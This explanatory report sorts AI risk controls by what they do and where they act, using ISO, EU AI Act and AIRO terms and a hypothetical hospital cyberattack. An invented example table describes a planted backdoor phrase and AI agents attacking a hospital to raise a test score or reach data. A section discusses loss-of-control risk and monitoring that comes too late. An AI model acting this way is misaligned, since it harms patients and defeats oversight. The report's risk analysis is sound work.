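# Classifying AI risk controls by what they do and where they act

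## What a risk control is

A risk control is a measure that detects, evaluates, reduces or removes a risk. Examples include a fuse, a fire drill, a bank's limit on cash withdrawals and a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use many controls at once. They test a model before release, train it to refuse some requests, watch for customers who abuse it and keep plans for when something goes wrong. From a list of these measures alone, it is hard to tell whether many of them guard against the same danger while another danger has no control. It helps to sort them by what each one does and where it acts between the origin of a risk and the people it harms.

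### A frayed cable and a hospital

In a café kitchen, a kettle's cable has frayed until bare copper shows. The cable is a *risk source*, something that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. A cook grabs it with wet hands and gets a shock. The shock is the *harmful event*, the occurrence by which the source starts to do harm. It burns his palm, and the burn is the *consequence*, the direct outcome of the event. He misses two weeks of shifts, and the lost income is the *impact*, the effect of the consequence on individuals, groups, society or the environment. Wet skin lets more current through than dry skin, so the cook's wet hands are a *vulnerability*, a property that makes someone or something susceptible to a risk source.

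*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, which people may express as a probability, a number of cases per year, or a word such as "rare". *Severity* is how bad an outcome is. With this cable, a mild shock may be quite likely on a busy morning, while a fatal shock is unlikely but has the highest possible severity.

The owner has several *controls* available. She can throw the cable away, wrap the bare part in tape, or fit a breaker that cuts the power when current leaks to earth. Insurance that replaces the cook's wages is also a control, though it doesn't make the cable any safer. If she only uses tape, some risk remains because the tape can peel off. The risk that remains after controls are in place is the *residual risk*.

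The same terms apply to AI. Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, and the model is good at finding weaknesses in software. A criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The model's skill is a risk source, and so is the criminal, who could not have managed the attack alone. The vulnerability is a hospital server that nobody has updated for a year. The break-in is the harmful event. Its consequence is that patient records become unreadable, and the impact is that surgeons postpone operations and some patients get sicker while they wait.

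The café owner could act at any point in her chain. In the hospital case no single party can, because only the company can change the model and only the hospital can update the server.

### Where the terms come from

Most of this vocabulary is older than modern AI. Engineers in industrial and product safety developed the practice of tracing a harm back to a hazard and putting protective measures between the two. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then wrote general guidance for organisations of every kind, the ISO 31000 series. Its vocabulary, ISO 31073, was published in 2022 and replaced a 2009 guide. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) contains the identical text. Industry has in turn adopted ISO's terms. For example, *Control*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), takes its definition word for word from ISO 31000. ISO is now revising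 that standard, and its *Risk management* lists a committee draft that will replace the current 2018 text.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin applied the ISO terms to AI in the AI Risk Ontology, or AIRO (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, *AIRO*, 2022). An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations that can hold between them, which software can search. The researchers began AIRO in 2021, while legislators were still writing the EU's AI Act. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) count seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and report that AIRO's concepts barely changed over that period. They also found that 22 of 63 works citing AIRO reused the ontology itself. They acknowledge that there is less evidence that it fits real systems, since they tried it on only one made-up exam-monitoring tool and two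 documented incidents.

### Three definitions of risk

ISO, the EU AI Act and AIRO each define risk differently. The Act's definition is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and AIRO's is in its online specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*.

| | Risk is... | Do gains count? | Whose interests are at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31073 | the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Yes | The organisation's |
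| EU AI Act | the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm | No | Those of people whose health, safety or fundamental rights an AI system could harm |
| AIRO | a state of uncertainty about an AI system that has the potential to cause harm, described by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity | No | Those of individuals, groups, society and the environment |

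Under ISO's definition, the café owner takes a risk when she orders a new brand of coffee, because sales may turn out better or worse than she expected. Counting deviations in both directions suits a board of directors that wants to weigh threats and opportunities together, but the definition doesn't clearly account for injured people. ISO 31073 has no entry for harm, severity or impact, so a hospital that used it alone could record the break-in only as damage to its budget and reputation. A note does tie objectives to the needs and expectations of "all relevant interested parties", and a patient whose operation is called off surely has an interest. In practice, though, the organisation sets its own objectives and decides who is relevant.

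The Act's definition of risk covers only potential harm, not potential gains. In *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides, European Commission staff match it to other EU product law, which covers machinery, medical devices and toys, and to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older guide for safety standards. They contrast it with definitions based on the "effect of uncertainty". The Act's definition leaves out how the harm comes about. Two systems can have the same probability of the same harm, one because of bad training data and the other because its users trust it too much, and the definition doesn't indicate where to intervene. The Act also doesn't define harm or hazard. The slides supply the usual product-safety meanings, with harm as injury or damage and hazard as a potential source of harm. A burned palm fits this meaning of harm more easily than the loss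 of a job because a biased system misjudged someone, although the Act does cover fundamental rights.

AIRO's definition does include the path, which makes it a good base for classifying controls. It is less useful for measuring the size of a risk. The AIRO specification sensibly allows every link of the chain to have a likelihood, but only consequences and impacts to have a severity. However, its definition of severity, "Indicates the level of severity", is circular, and it gives no rule for combining severity with likelihood. AIRO also uses "risk" for both the whole uncertain state and the single link between source and consequence, which ISO calls an "event". Calling that link a "harmful event" avoids the ambiguity.

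Golpayegani and colleagues restricted their 2026 work to AI systems because the Act has a separate risk process for general-purpose models. The hospital case therefore applies AIRO slightly outside that scope. This is probably harmless, because in the ontology a general-purpose model is one kind of component of an AI system, and a component can have its own risks.

### Why consequence and impact are separate

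ISO 31073 defines a consequence as the outcome of an event affecting objectives, and its chain ends there. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the Act needs standards about risks to individuals. The AIRO researchers cite the same concern as their reason for adding a further link, called impact. In AIRO, a consequence is the direct outcome, which may or may not involve anyone outside the organisation, and an impact is the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment.

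Uber's use of facial recognition shows the difference between a consequence and an impact. The system checked that the person at the wheel was the registered driver. If it failed to recognise someone twice in a row, the driver could lose their contract and both the driver and vehicle licences. Golpayegani and colleagues classified bias in the training of the algorithm as the risk source and inaccuracy in identifying Black, Asian and minority ethnic drivers as the risk. The consequence was that the system failed to identify some of these drivers, and the impact was unfair dismissal. Without a separate entry for impact, a company would record an error rate to improve but not the drivers' dismissals.

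The boundaries between risk, consequence and impact are not always sharp. In the Uber record, the risk and the consequence are worded almost identically. The cook's burn counts as a consequence, although it is already a harm to a person. AIRO classes impact as a kind of consequence. People who apply the scheme will sometimes disagree about where one ends and the next begins, and they will need to write down which reading they chose.

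European standard-writers have meanwhile taken the Act's approach. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went to the European standards body's members for comment in May 2026, covers providers of AI systems and the hazards of those systems. The abstract in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, limits the risk management process to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

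### What counts as a control

ISO 31073 defines a risk control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". Fresh insulation modifies a risk by making a shock less likely. A control that maintains a risk keeps it from growing. If an electrician replaces every cable in the café on a fixed schedule, the chance of a shock stays roughly the same, but without the schedule it would gradually rise. The definition covers processes, policies, devices and practices. Modifying a risk can also mean raising it, and ISO's notes on risk treatment, its term for the process of modifying risk, include taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

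AIRO's researchers, Golpayegani and colleagues, applied the general idea to harm. In 2026, they defined a control as a measure used to detect, mitigate or eliminate a risk source, a risk, a consequence or an impact. By this definition, the hospital's stock of paper forms is a control because it lets nurses keep treating patients while the computers are down, even though it does nothing to stop a break-in.

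ISO's notes on treatment already mention removing a risk source and changing the consequences, so this widening is a smaller change than it first appears. AIRO adds a way to record which link a control acts on, whereas ISO's definition only has it acting on "risk" as a whole. AIRO also gives detection a clearer place. An alarm that nobody answers modifies nothing, so it is hard to say whether it meets ISO's definition.

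Neither definition requires a control to work. ISO adds in a note that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. Spain's VioGén system is an example. Police use it to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person, and the estimate helps determine whether she gets protection. The score depends on a questionnaire with ambiguous questions, so officers could raise the score by hand. This control depended on officers doubting the score, but Golpayegani and colleagues cite an external audit's finding that in most cases officers trusted it despite warning signs. The researchers recorded this over-reliance as a second risk and found no information about any control against it.

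Residual risk therefore includes both the risk that remains when a control works and the chance that the control fails. Under ISO's definition, it can also include risk that nobody has identified, such as a second frayed cable behind the café's fridge.

### Function and stage

The *function* of a control is what it does. A control can detect something, evaluate it, mitigate it or eliminate it. Mitigating it means lowering its likelihood or severity without bringing it to zero, and eliminating it means making it impossible within a stated scope. Evaluation is an addition to AIRO's three verbs, and it covers measures that assess the size of a danger without changing it, such as a test of how well a model can break into computers.

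The *stage* of a control is the link in the chain on which it acts: source, event, consequence or impact. The stage does not depend on when the control is applied. A company that retrains its model a year after release to make it worse at finding software flaws is still acting on the source.

Suppose the company in the hospital case runs a monitor that alerts its staff when a customer seems to be using the model to break into a computer. The hospital runs software that alerts its technicians when patient files start to become unreadable in bulk. Both controls detect, but the monitor acts on the harmful event and the software acts on the consequence, so knowing that a control detects is not enough to tell where it acts. If the company changes its monitor to also cut the customer off at once, some break-ins will fail halfway, so the monitor now mitigates as well as detects. This change cannot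 be seen from the stage alone, because the monitor still acts on the event.

Sorting controls by function alone can also hide gaps. A hospital might count six detectors without noticing that all six detect break-ins and that nobody has backed up the patient records.

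## Drawing the chain from source to impact

The easiest way to draw the chain is to start with the harmful event in the middle, then work back to its sources and forward to its consequences and impacts. A group that starts from a list of worries often puts "hacking", "biased data" and "loss of trust" side by side, although these belong to different links in the chain.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several of the methods safety engineers have for both directions. In a fishbone analysis, a group draws the event as the head of a fish and adds possible causes as its bones. In scenario analysis, a group works forward by extending past trends and imagining credible futures. Nuclear engineers combine a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event to its root causes, with an event tree, which maps what could follow once something has gone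 wrong.

Past cases can suggest which event to name. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm from AI systems, so it can't include events that have never happened. Reporting is also voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the collection may reflect what drew public attention more than what was most probable or most severe.

### The hospital case as a chain

For the hospital, the harmful event is the break-in. The company that sells the model should choose an earlier event, because by the time of the break-in the model has already given its help. From here on, the event is the model giving usable help, meaning help that the user can act on, and the break-in is the consequence.

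| Link | Hospital case | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A model able to find software flaws, and a malicious user | 1,000 attempts a year |
| Event | The model gives usable help | 0.2 of attempts |
| Consequence | The user breaches a hospital system | 0.05 of attempts with usable help |
| Impact | The breach delays treatment | 0.3 of breaches |

Nobody has measured these figures; they only show how the calculation works. Of 1,000 attempts a year, 200 get usable help. Ten of those 200 lead to a breach, and three of the ten breaches delay treatment:

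1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 3 cases of delayed treatment a year

Each fraction applies only to the attempts that got through the link before it. The 0.05, for example, is the share of attempts with usable help that led to a breach, so it doesn't apply to all 1,000 attempts. A "case" is one attack that delays treatment, whether it affects one patient or hundreds, so the result measures how often cases occur but not how severe they are. It is also an average, and if the attempts are independent, about one year in twenty would have no cases.

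The 3 cases are the *inherent risk*, the level of risk before any mitigation. All 3 can be attributed to the model only because the attackers in this example could not succeed without it. Some real attackers would succeed using other tools. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework by Murray and colleagues that accounts for this by setting a baseline without AI for each scenario. Researchers have applied the framework to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

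The four figures can also depend on each other. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to attack smaller firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI collects email addresses, writes the malware and drafts convincing messages, so the attacks take less skill and time and can become both more frequent and more successful. In the hospital case, a more capable model would raise the 0.2 and probably the 1,000 too, since an easier attack attracts more people.

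### AIRO's links and the bow-tie

The four links come from the specification *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, which joins them with three relations. A source "is risk source for" a risk, a risk "has consequence", and a consequence "has impact". (AIRO uses "risk" to mean the harmful event.) Because AIRO classes an impact as a kind of consequence, an impact can have further impacts. For example, the chain can continue from a delayed operation to the patient losing her job.

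AIRO also classes misuse as a risk, not as a risk source. In the hospital case, the malicious user is therefore a source, and his use of the model is part of the event. This rule helps when people disagree about where a malicious user belongs in the chain.

A *bow-tie diagram* has a single event at its centre, drawn as the knot of the tie. Lines fan out from the knot to threats on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers marked on the left-hand lines should stop threats from causing the event, and those on the right-hand lines should limit the consequences. In effect, the diagram is a fault tree turned on its side and joined to an event tree.

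The bow-tie works better in a meeting about one event, because anyone can read it without training and see which lines have no barrier. Its weakness is that "consequences" covers everything on the right side, so a team can write "data breach" there and stop before considering how it affects the patients. Splitting the right side into one column for consequences and another for impacts fixes this.

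AIRO works better than bow-ties for a large collection of records. One source can lead to many risks, so a company with fifty products would need many bow-ties that repeat the same threats. With AIRO, software can search all the records at once, for example to find every source that can end in delayed treatment. But few people would want to plan a hospital's defences by reading such records, so it makes sense to draw the bow-tie first and then store it in AIRO's terms.

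### AND branches and OR branches

So far the hospital chain is a single line. Real chains branch, and the type of branch determines how to calculate the probability.

An *AND branch* joins conditions that must all hold. Help is usable only if the model finds a real flaw in the hospital's software and the user understands the answer well enough to act on it. Suppose the model finds a real flaw in 0.4 of attempts, and the user understands the answer in 0.5 of those. The probability of usable help is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the figure in the table. The 0.5 should be measured only on attempts in which the model found a flaw, because users may understand most of the model's answers but struggle with the ones that describe a real attack.

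An *OR branch* joins conditions that are each enough alone. An attacker with usable help might get in through the server that nobody has updated, with a probability of 0.03, or by tricking a nurse into giving away her password, with a probability of 0.02. If every attacker tries both routes and they are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0494

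This is close enough to the 0.05 in the table. Adding 0.03 and 0.02 gives 0.05, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the few attacks in which both routes work. The error grows with the probabilities. For two routes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, addition gives an impossible 1.3, while the correct answer is 0.88.

A control can stop an event at an AND branch by preventing any one of the conditions, but at an OR branch every route has to be blocked. For example, if the hospital updates its server, the nurse can still give away her password. AIRO's three relations don't record which kind of branch joins two sources, so anyone storing a chain in AIRO's terms should add a note saying which it is.

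### Moving the central event

People often divide controls into prevention, which comes before the harmful event, and response, which comes after it. Whether a control counts as prevention or response depends on which event is at the centre, as four measures from the hospital case show.

| Measure | Event: the model gives usable help | Event: the user breaches the hospital | Event: the breach delays treatment |
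|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model worse at finding flaws | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Update the hospital's server | Response | Prevention | Prevention |
| Keep a spare copy of patient records | Response | Response | Prevention |
| Send waiting patients to another hospital | Response | Response | Response |

As with a control's stage, only the position on the chain matters, so the server update is a response in the first column even if the hospital installed it months before the attack.

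The measures are the same in every column. A company could therefore claim to put more of its effort into prevention just by naming a later event. Two organisations that want to compare their controls must first agree on the event. The company and the hospital may each have good reasons for their choice, since each wants to see what it can do before its own event happens. If they share one chain, they can keep the four links fixed and avoid the words "prevention" and "response".

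### Looking for missing sources

Most people will think of the criminal straight away. A checklist helps with sources that are less obvious, and one candidate is the Causal Taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by three properties:

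- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, the point at which the AI goes into use.

Each property also has an "other" level for risks that are mixed or unclear. Excluding "other" leaves eight combinations, and a group can try to think of a risk for each one. The entries below are invented.

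| Entity and intent | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | An engineer plants a secret phrase that makes the model help with attacks | A criminal asks for help with a break-in |
| Human, unintentional | The company trains the model on attack code without thinking about misuse | A security tester publishes the model's findings before the hospital can fix the flaws |
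| AI, intentional | An AI agent attacks a real hospital during a test because this raises its score | An AI agent breaks into a hospital because its task needs the data stored there |
| AI, unintentional | An AI agent in a test mistakes a real hospital's server for a practice copy | The model answers a student's harmless question with a working attack |

Three of the entries don't fit the hospital chain, whose chosen event is the model helping a malicious user. That event doesn't happen if an agent attacks the hospital on its own. These entries need a separate chain with a different event, and a control such as checking customers' identities wouldn't address them.

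Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomy for a somewhat different purpose, which was to describe how existing frameworks explain the origins of risks. They acknowledge that it simplifies reality, because many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems. About 21% of the risks they coded went into the "other" category for this kind of reason. The hospital case arguably belongs there too, because it requires both a capable model and a criminal. The timing property also fits the hospital's neglected server poorly, because the neglect has nothing to do with when the company released its model. The grid is useful for prompting ideas, but filling every cell doesn't mean the list of sources is complete.

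Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on *capabilities* (what a model can do) and *propensities* (what it tends to do). The frameworks cover *affordances* (roughly, the tools and access a model has) and the setting in which people use the model less systematically. In the hospital case, the same model is more dangerous if it can scan the internet and run code than if it can only write text, so the chain should list that access as a separate source.

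Golpayegani and colleagues provide a ready-made list in the Vocabulary of AI Risks, a companion to AIRO. It has 44 risk sources but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts, so it is more useful for tracing an event back to its sources than forward to its consequences and impacts.

### Common errors

A common error is to name a harm as a source. If someone writes "cyberattacks on hospitals" in the source column, the only control it suggests is to prevent cyberattacks, which is no help. A simple test is whether the thing could exist for years without hurting anyone. A model's skill at finding flaws or an outdated server could, but a delayed operation could not, so the delay belongs further along the chain.

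Another is to stop at harm to the company. The hospital chain could easily end with "the press blames our model" or "we pay a fine". Analysts sometimes stop there on purpose. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI developer and defined losses from that developer's perspective, such as the loss of intellectual property. They admit that this seems to understate the stakes, but argue that including society's losses would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. Their choice is reasonable for a study of one organisation's internal workings but bad for sorting controls, because the chain would have no link at which to place measures that protect patients.

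Merging separate pathways is harder to spot, because the total can still be right. Suppose that experienced criminals make 100 of the 1,000 attempts and cause nine of the ten breaches, while amateurs make the other 900 attempts and cause one. The company then finds a way to keep out every amateur. The merged chain gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.3 cases of delayed treatment a year, a drop of 90%. But the experienced criminals still cause nine breaches, which lead to 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 cases. Two groups need separate chains if their probabilities differ this much or if a control would affect only one of them.

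### The objection from systems theory

Some safety engineers think a line is the wrong picture. The best-known is Nancy Leveson, who developed an account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her central claim that in complex systems that rely on software, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component. In STAMP, a controller keeps a process within safe limits by sending it commands and receiving feedback, and an accident happens when this loop fails to do so.

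System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying this idea. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, the analyst identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Second, she maps who controls what and what feedback they get. Third, she works out how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, she looks for what might cause this.

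In the hospital case, one such command is the company's decision to close a customer's account. Following the four kinds of unsafe command that Barrett and colleagues list, the company could:

- fail to close the criminal's account;
- close an account when it shouldn't, such as that of a hospital's own security staff who are using the model to find flaws;
- close the criminal's account too late;
- close it for too short a time, so that he comes back the next day.

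In the example of the account that closes too late, the monitor raises an alarm within minutes, a reviewer gets to it after lunch, and a manager approves the closure before the end of the day, as company policy requires. By then the break-in, which took an hour, is over. Every part worked as intended, and a chain with "monitor" written on it would look well protected. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside a company. Slow procedures or delayed feedback could make the order to stop the agent come too late. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their monitoring of such agents takes place after a session has ended.

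Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties but decided against them because these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts, miss dangerous interactions, and assume a clear triggering event. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a method for studying how ordinary work varies from day to day, to describe how safeguards could weaken without anything breaking. Staff grant more and more exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but all of them weaken the safeguards. A feedback loop can also form because the agent reads the existing code before it writes more, so its own habits gradually become the standard by which people and tests judge its later work.

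The hospital chain may also contain a loop. If a hospital pays a ransom, the criminals have money for more attacks, and the number of attempts at the start of the chain rises above 1,000. A chain drawn as a line from left to right doesn't show this loop.

### How far the objection holds

The part of the objection about broken components is weaker against this kind of chain than against a fault tree, because a risk source doesn't have to be broken. The model in the hospital case works exactly as its makers intended, and its skill is still a source. Slow approval can also be a source, once somebody has noticed it. STPA is a good way to notice it, and an analyst can then add what she finds to the chain. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) finds that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and suggests using it to complement existing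 practices or check their coverage.

There is little evidence that STPA finds more than a carefully drawn chain would. Mylius compares STPA with unstructured methods such as expert workshops. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with alternatives, and Carlucci and colleagues rejected the bow-tie on principle without trying it. The most concrete result comes from outside AI safety, in a pilot at Google that Mylius cites. Two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects. By Google's account, doing this work at the outset would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. The pilot suggests that STPA is worth the effort, but it doesn't show that a chain would have missed the same defects.

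STPA has limits too. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis method that can guarantee finding every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues note that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that a STAMP model always leaves out part of the system, and that a more detailed model makes it more tempting to treat a passed analysis as proof of safety.

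The disagreement about numbers is harder to settle. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports Leveson's argument that "probability is unknowable", which would rule out a calculation like the one for the hospital. Carlucci and colleagues take a narrower position. They accept that analysts have been able to break cyber misuse into steps and estimate each one, because there is a standard breakdown of attacks and decades of data about them. They think every part of this approach fails for a loss of control over AI, because there is no agreed way to divide the process into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature. The narrower position seems right. The hospital figures are invented, but a company and a group of hospitals could at least begin to estimate them from their own records.

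The objection is strongest for gradual harm to society. Barrett and colleagues describe a concern that people could slowly lose power as society comes to depend on AI. For example, hospitals might let a model take over more of their diagnoses each year. Doctors would get less practice and grow worse at spotting its mistakes, so they would rely on it more. Hospitals that held back would look slow and expensive next to their neighbours, and most would eventually follow. The harmful event would not happen on any particular day. Any choice of event, such as the first time that no doctor on a ward can check a diagnosis, would be arbitrary, and most of the harm might already have happened by then. For this kind of risk, it is better to start by mapping who controls what and how the feedback loops work, and then to draw chains only for the particular failures found on the map.

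## Collecting controls from existing catalogues

The company in the hospital case can think of some controls itself, such as refusing to help with attacks or closing a criminal's account. It can find many more in *catalogues*, published lists of controls arranged in categories. A catalogue saves work and includes measures that a team would otherwise overlook. However, most compilers sort controls for purposes other than showing function and stage, so it helps to know how they chose their categories.

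### The MIT taxonomy

A good place to start is the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, from the same MIT programme as the AI Risk Repository. It is based on 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic papers, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*). The researchers extracted 831 *mitigations*, which they define as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. Their list also includes tests and audits, which reveal a risk without reducing it, so their "mitigation" is about as broad as this report's "control" and broader than the function of mitigating.

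They began with four of the documents and tried five ways of grouping what they found:

- by step of risk management, such as identifying, assessing or reducing a risk;
- by stage of the AI system's lifecycle, from design and training to deployment and use;
- by who designs, carries out, enforces or is affected by the mitigation;
- by the risk that the mitigation addresses;
- by whether it targets the technical system or the behaviour of people and organisations, a distinction they call technical versus socio-technical.

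They chose a mixture of the lifecycle and socio-technical groupings because it fit the most mitigations. They then revised the categories to include the items that didn't fit and tried the new version on another document. After three rounds, they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which cover 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%).

| Category | What it covers | Mitigations | Largest subcategories |
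|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Process | Testing, data handling, access rules, monitoring and incident response | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
| Governance & Oversight | Structures and policies that make people accountable for decisions about AI | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency & Accountability | Giving information to outsiders, and giving users ways to complain or appeal | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
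| Technical & Security | Engineering safeguards for models, their infrastructure and their output | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
| Unclassified | Mostly quality assurance, strategy and communications | 16 (2%) | None |

Only nine of the mitigations concern model alignment, meaning methods that make a model follow human values and intentions, but the researchers warn against treating the counts as a measure of importance. Two documents supply 373 of the mitigations, or 45%: a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a British government guide to safety at leading AI companies. The distribution depends heavily on how finely these two government bodies divided up their advice. Most of the 13 documents also address the developers and deployers of the most capable models, so a hospital would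 find fewer measures that it could take itself.

The 98% shows that the categories are broad, as the researchers intended. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier and longer account of the work, acknowledges that aiming for breadth made the taxonomy less coherent and says the other groupings could also be useful. The grouping by step of risk management comes closest to sorting by function. None of the five groupings is based on where mitigations act on the causal chain. The lifecycle grouping sounds similar, but it records when someone applies a control, which doesn't determine the control's stage on that chain.

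Many of the 16 unclassified items, such as "avoiding hype" and "safety-first culture", are hard to turn into a specific action. But one item, training a model so that malicious modifications become too expensive while ordinary ones stay affordable, is a concrete technical control on a risk source. Anyone who searched only the 23 subcategories would miss it.

### One name for many measures

All 13 documents recommend "risk management", but Saeri and colleagues found that they define it differently. Most of the definitions include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. NIST adds governance, the rules and culture that keep those steps going, and some documents add monitoring after release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives three examples of what the team filed under this heading: assessing whether an AI lab's safety framework is adequate, carrying out STPA, and making stricter checks before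 buying a generative AI system. It warns that an organisation could do almost anything that identifies, evaluates or reduces a risk and claim to be practising risk management. The term confuses experts too. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest rate for any practice in the survey.

*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues briefly discuss it as another term with several meanings, citing earlier work that found many methods, many kinds of threat and little agreement on who should do it. Two other catalogues show the difference in meaning more clearly. Google's *Controls*, part of the company's guidance on securing AI, uses the term for attacks on "AI infrastructure and products" to find improvements in security and privacy. *The Unified Control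 Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) uses it for probing what a system can do, how people could misuse it and whether it behaves harmfully in ways nobody intended.

In the hospital case, Google's kind of red team might check whether a thief could steal the model, while a team following Eisenberg and colleagues would check whether the model helps a criminal break into a hospital. After either exercise, the company could truthfully report that it had done red teaming, but only the second exercise addresses the harmful event in the chain.

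### What organisations do after an incident

The documents behind the MIT taxonomy mostly set out what organisations should do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied what organisations did once something had gone wrong. They combined news articles from the AI Incident Database and two similar collections, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, which gave them 9,705 articles. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini language model extract any response that an article explicitly mentioned, and it found responses in 6,893 of them. (Their methods section gives 6,902.)

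GPT-5-mini also proposed categories for the responses, which the researchers compared by hand with MIT's. Where they found no match, they created new subcategories, nine in all. Seven of these belong to four new categories:

- **Corrective & Restrictive Actions:** removing a feature, taking a service offline or pausing its use in a particular country or sector.
- **Legal, Regulatory & Enforcement Actions:** lawsuits, court orders, government investigations and fines.
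- **Financial, Economic & Market Controls:** compensation, sanctions, and bans on buying or selling a product.
- **Avoidance & Denial:** rejecting responsibility, or denying that any harm occurred.

The remaining two extend MIT's existing categories. One covers investigations into the causes of an incident, and the other covers training and support, including counselling for victims.

GPT-5-mini labelled the responses in each article with up to five of the extended taxonomy's 32 subcategories. It assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. The reported 67% expansion of the original taxonomy is the number of these new labels divided by the 14,365 labels in the original subcategories. The number of subcategories grew by 39%, from 23 to 32.

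Many of the additions involve people outside the organisation that built or used the AI, such as judges, regulators and buyers. A guide written for developers has little reason to recommend fining them. Other additions act at the end of the chain, after people have been hurt. Compensation for a patient whose operation was delayed reduces the impact on her, as wage insurance does for the cook, but it does not prevent break-ins.

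The gap between recommendations and real responses is narrower than the four new categories make it appear, because the MIT taxonomy already includes emergency shutdowns, bans on high-stakes uses, and remedies for users. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that left it owing US$482 in refunds. That response fits the new subcategory for restrictions on systems and features, but it would also fit MIT's existing subcategory for incident response and recovery. Some of the 9,629 labels may therefore describe familiar measures in finer detail.

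### Limits of news reports and automatic labels

Popchanovska and colleagues list nine responses that GPT-5-mini extracted from an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. They include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and a statement that thousands of people would work around the clock to flag content. Removing the channels probably kept some children from seeing the videos. An apology may comfort parents but doesn't change what the app shows, and the statement is a promise the company may or may not have kept.

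News reports mostly contain what an organisation chose to announce or what a journalist found interesting. A company may fix a fault without any press coverage, so an article that mentions no response doesn't show that nobody responded. A notorious incident can also produce dozens of articles, so the label counts measure press coverage more than how often anyone acted. Despite the question in its title, the study doesn't measure whether the responses worked.

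The labels are uncertain. The researchers read 300 randomly chosen texts and adjusted their instructions to the model until they were satisfied with its accuracy, but they report no error rate. The share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% between versions of the instructions. This shows the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes every time.

Saeri and colleagues were more cautious because the AI models they tried using to extract mitigations sometimes missed items, merged several into one or invented items that weren't in the document. People checked the extractions against the documents and reviewed every classification. GPT-5-mini may do better with short news articles than older models did with long policy documents, but it is hard to know without an error rate. The study by Popchanovska and colleagues is a good source of ideas for controls, but it is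 weak evidence of how common each one is.

### Is denial a control?

Popchanovska and colleagues say that avoidance and denial limit an organisation's liability rather than directly reducing the underlying harm. Suppose the company in the hospital case announces that its model played no part in the break-in. The patients still wait for their operations, and the next criminal gets the same help from the model. The announcement doesn't detect, evaluate, mitigate or eliminate anything on the chain, so it isn't a control on the risk to patients.

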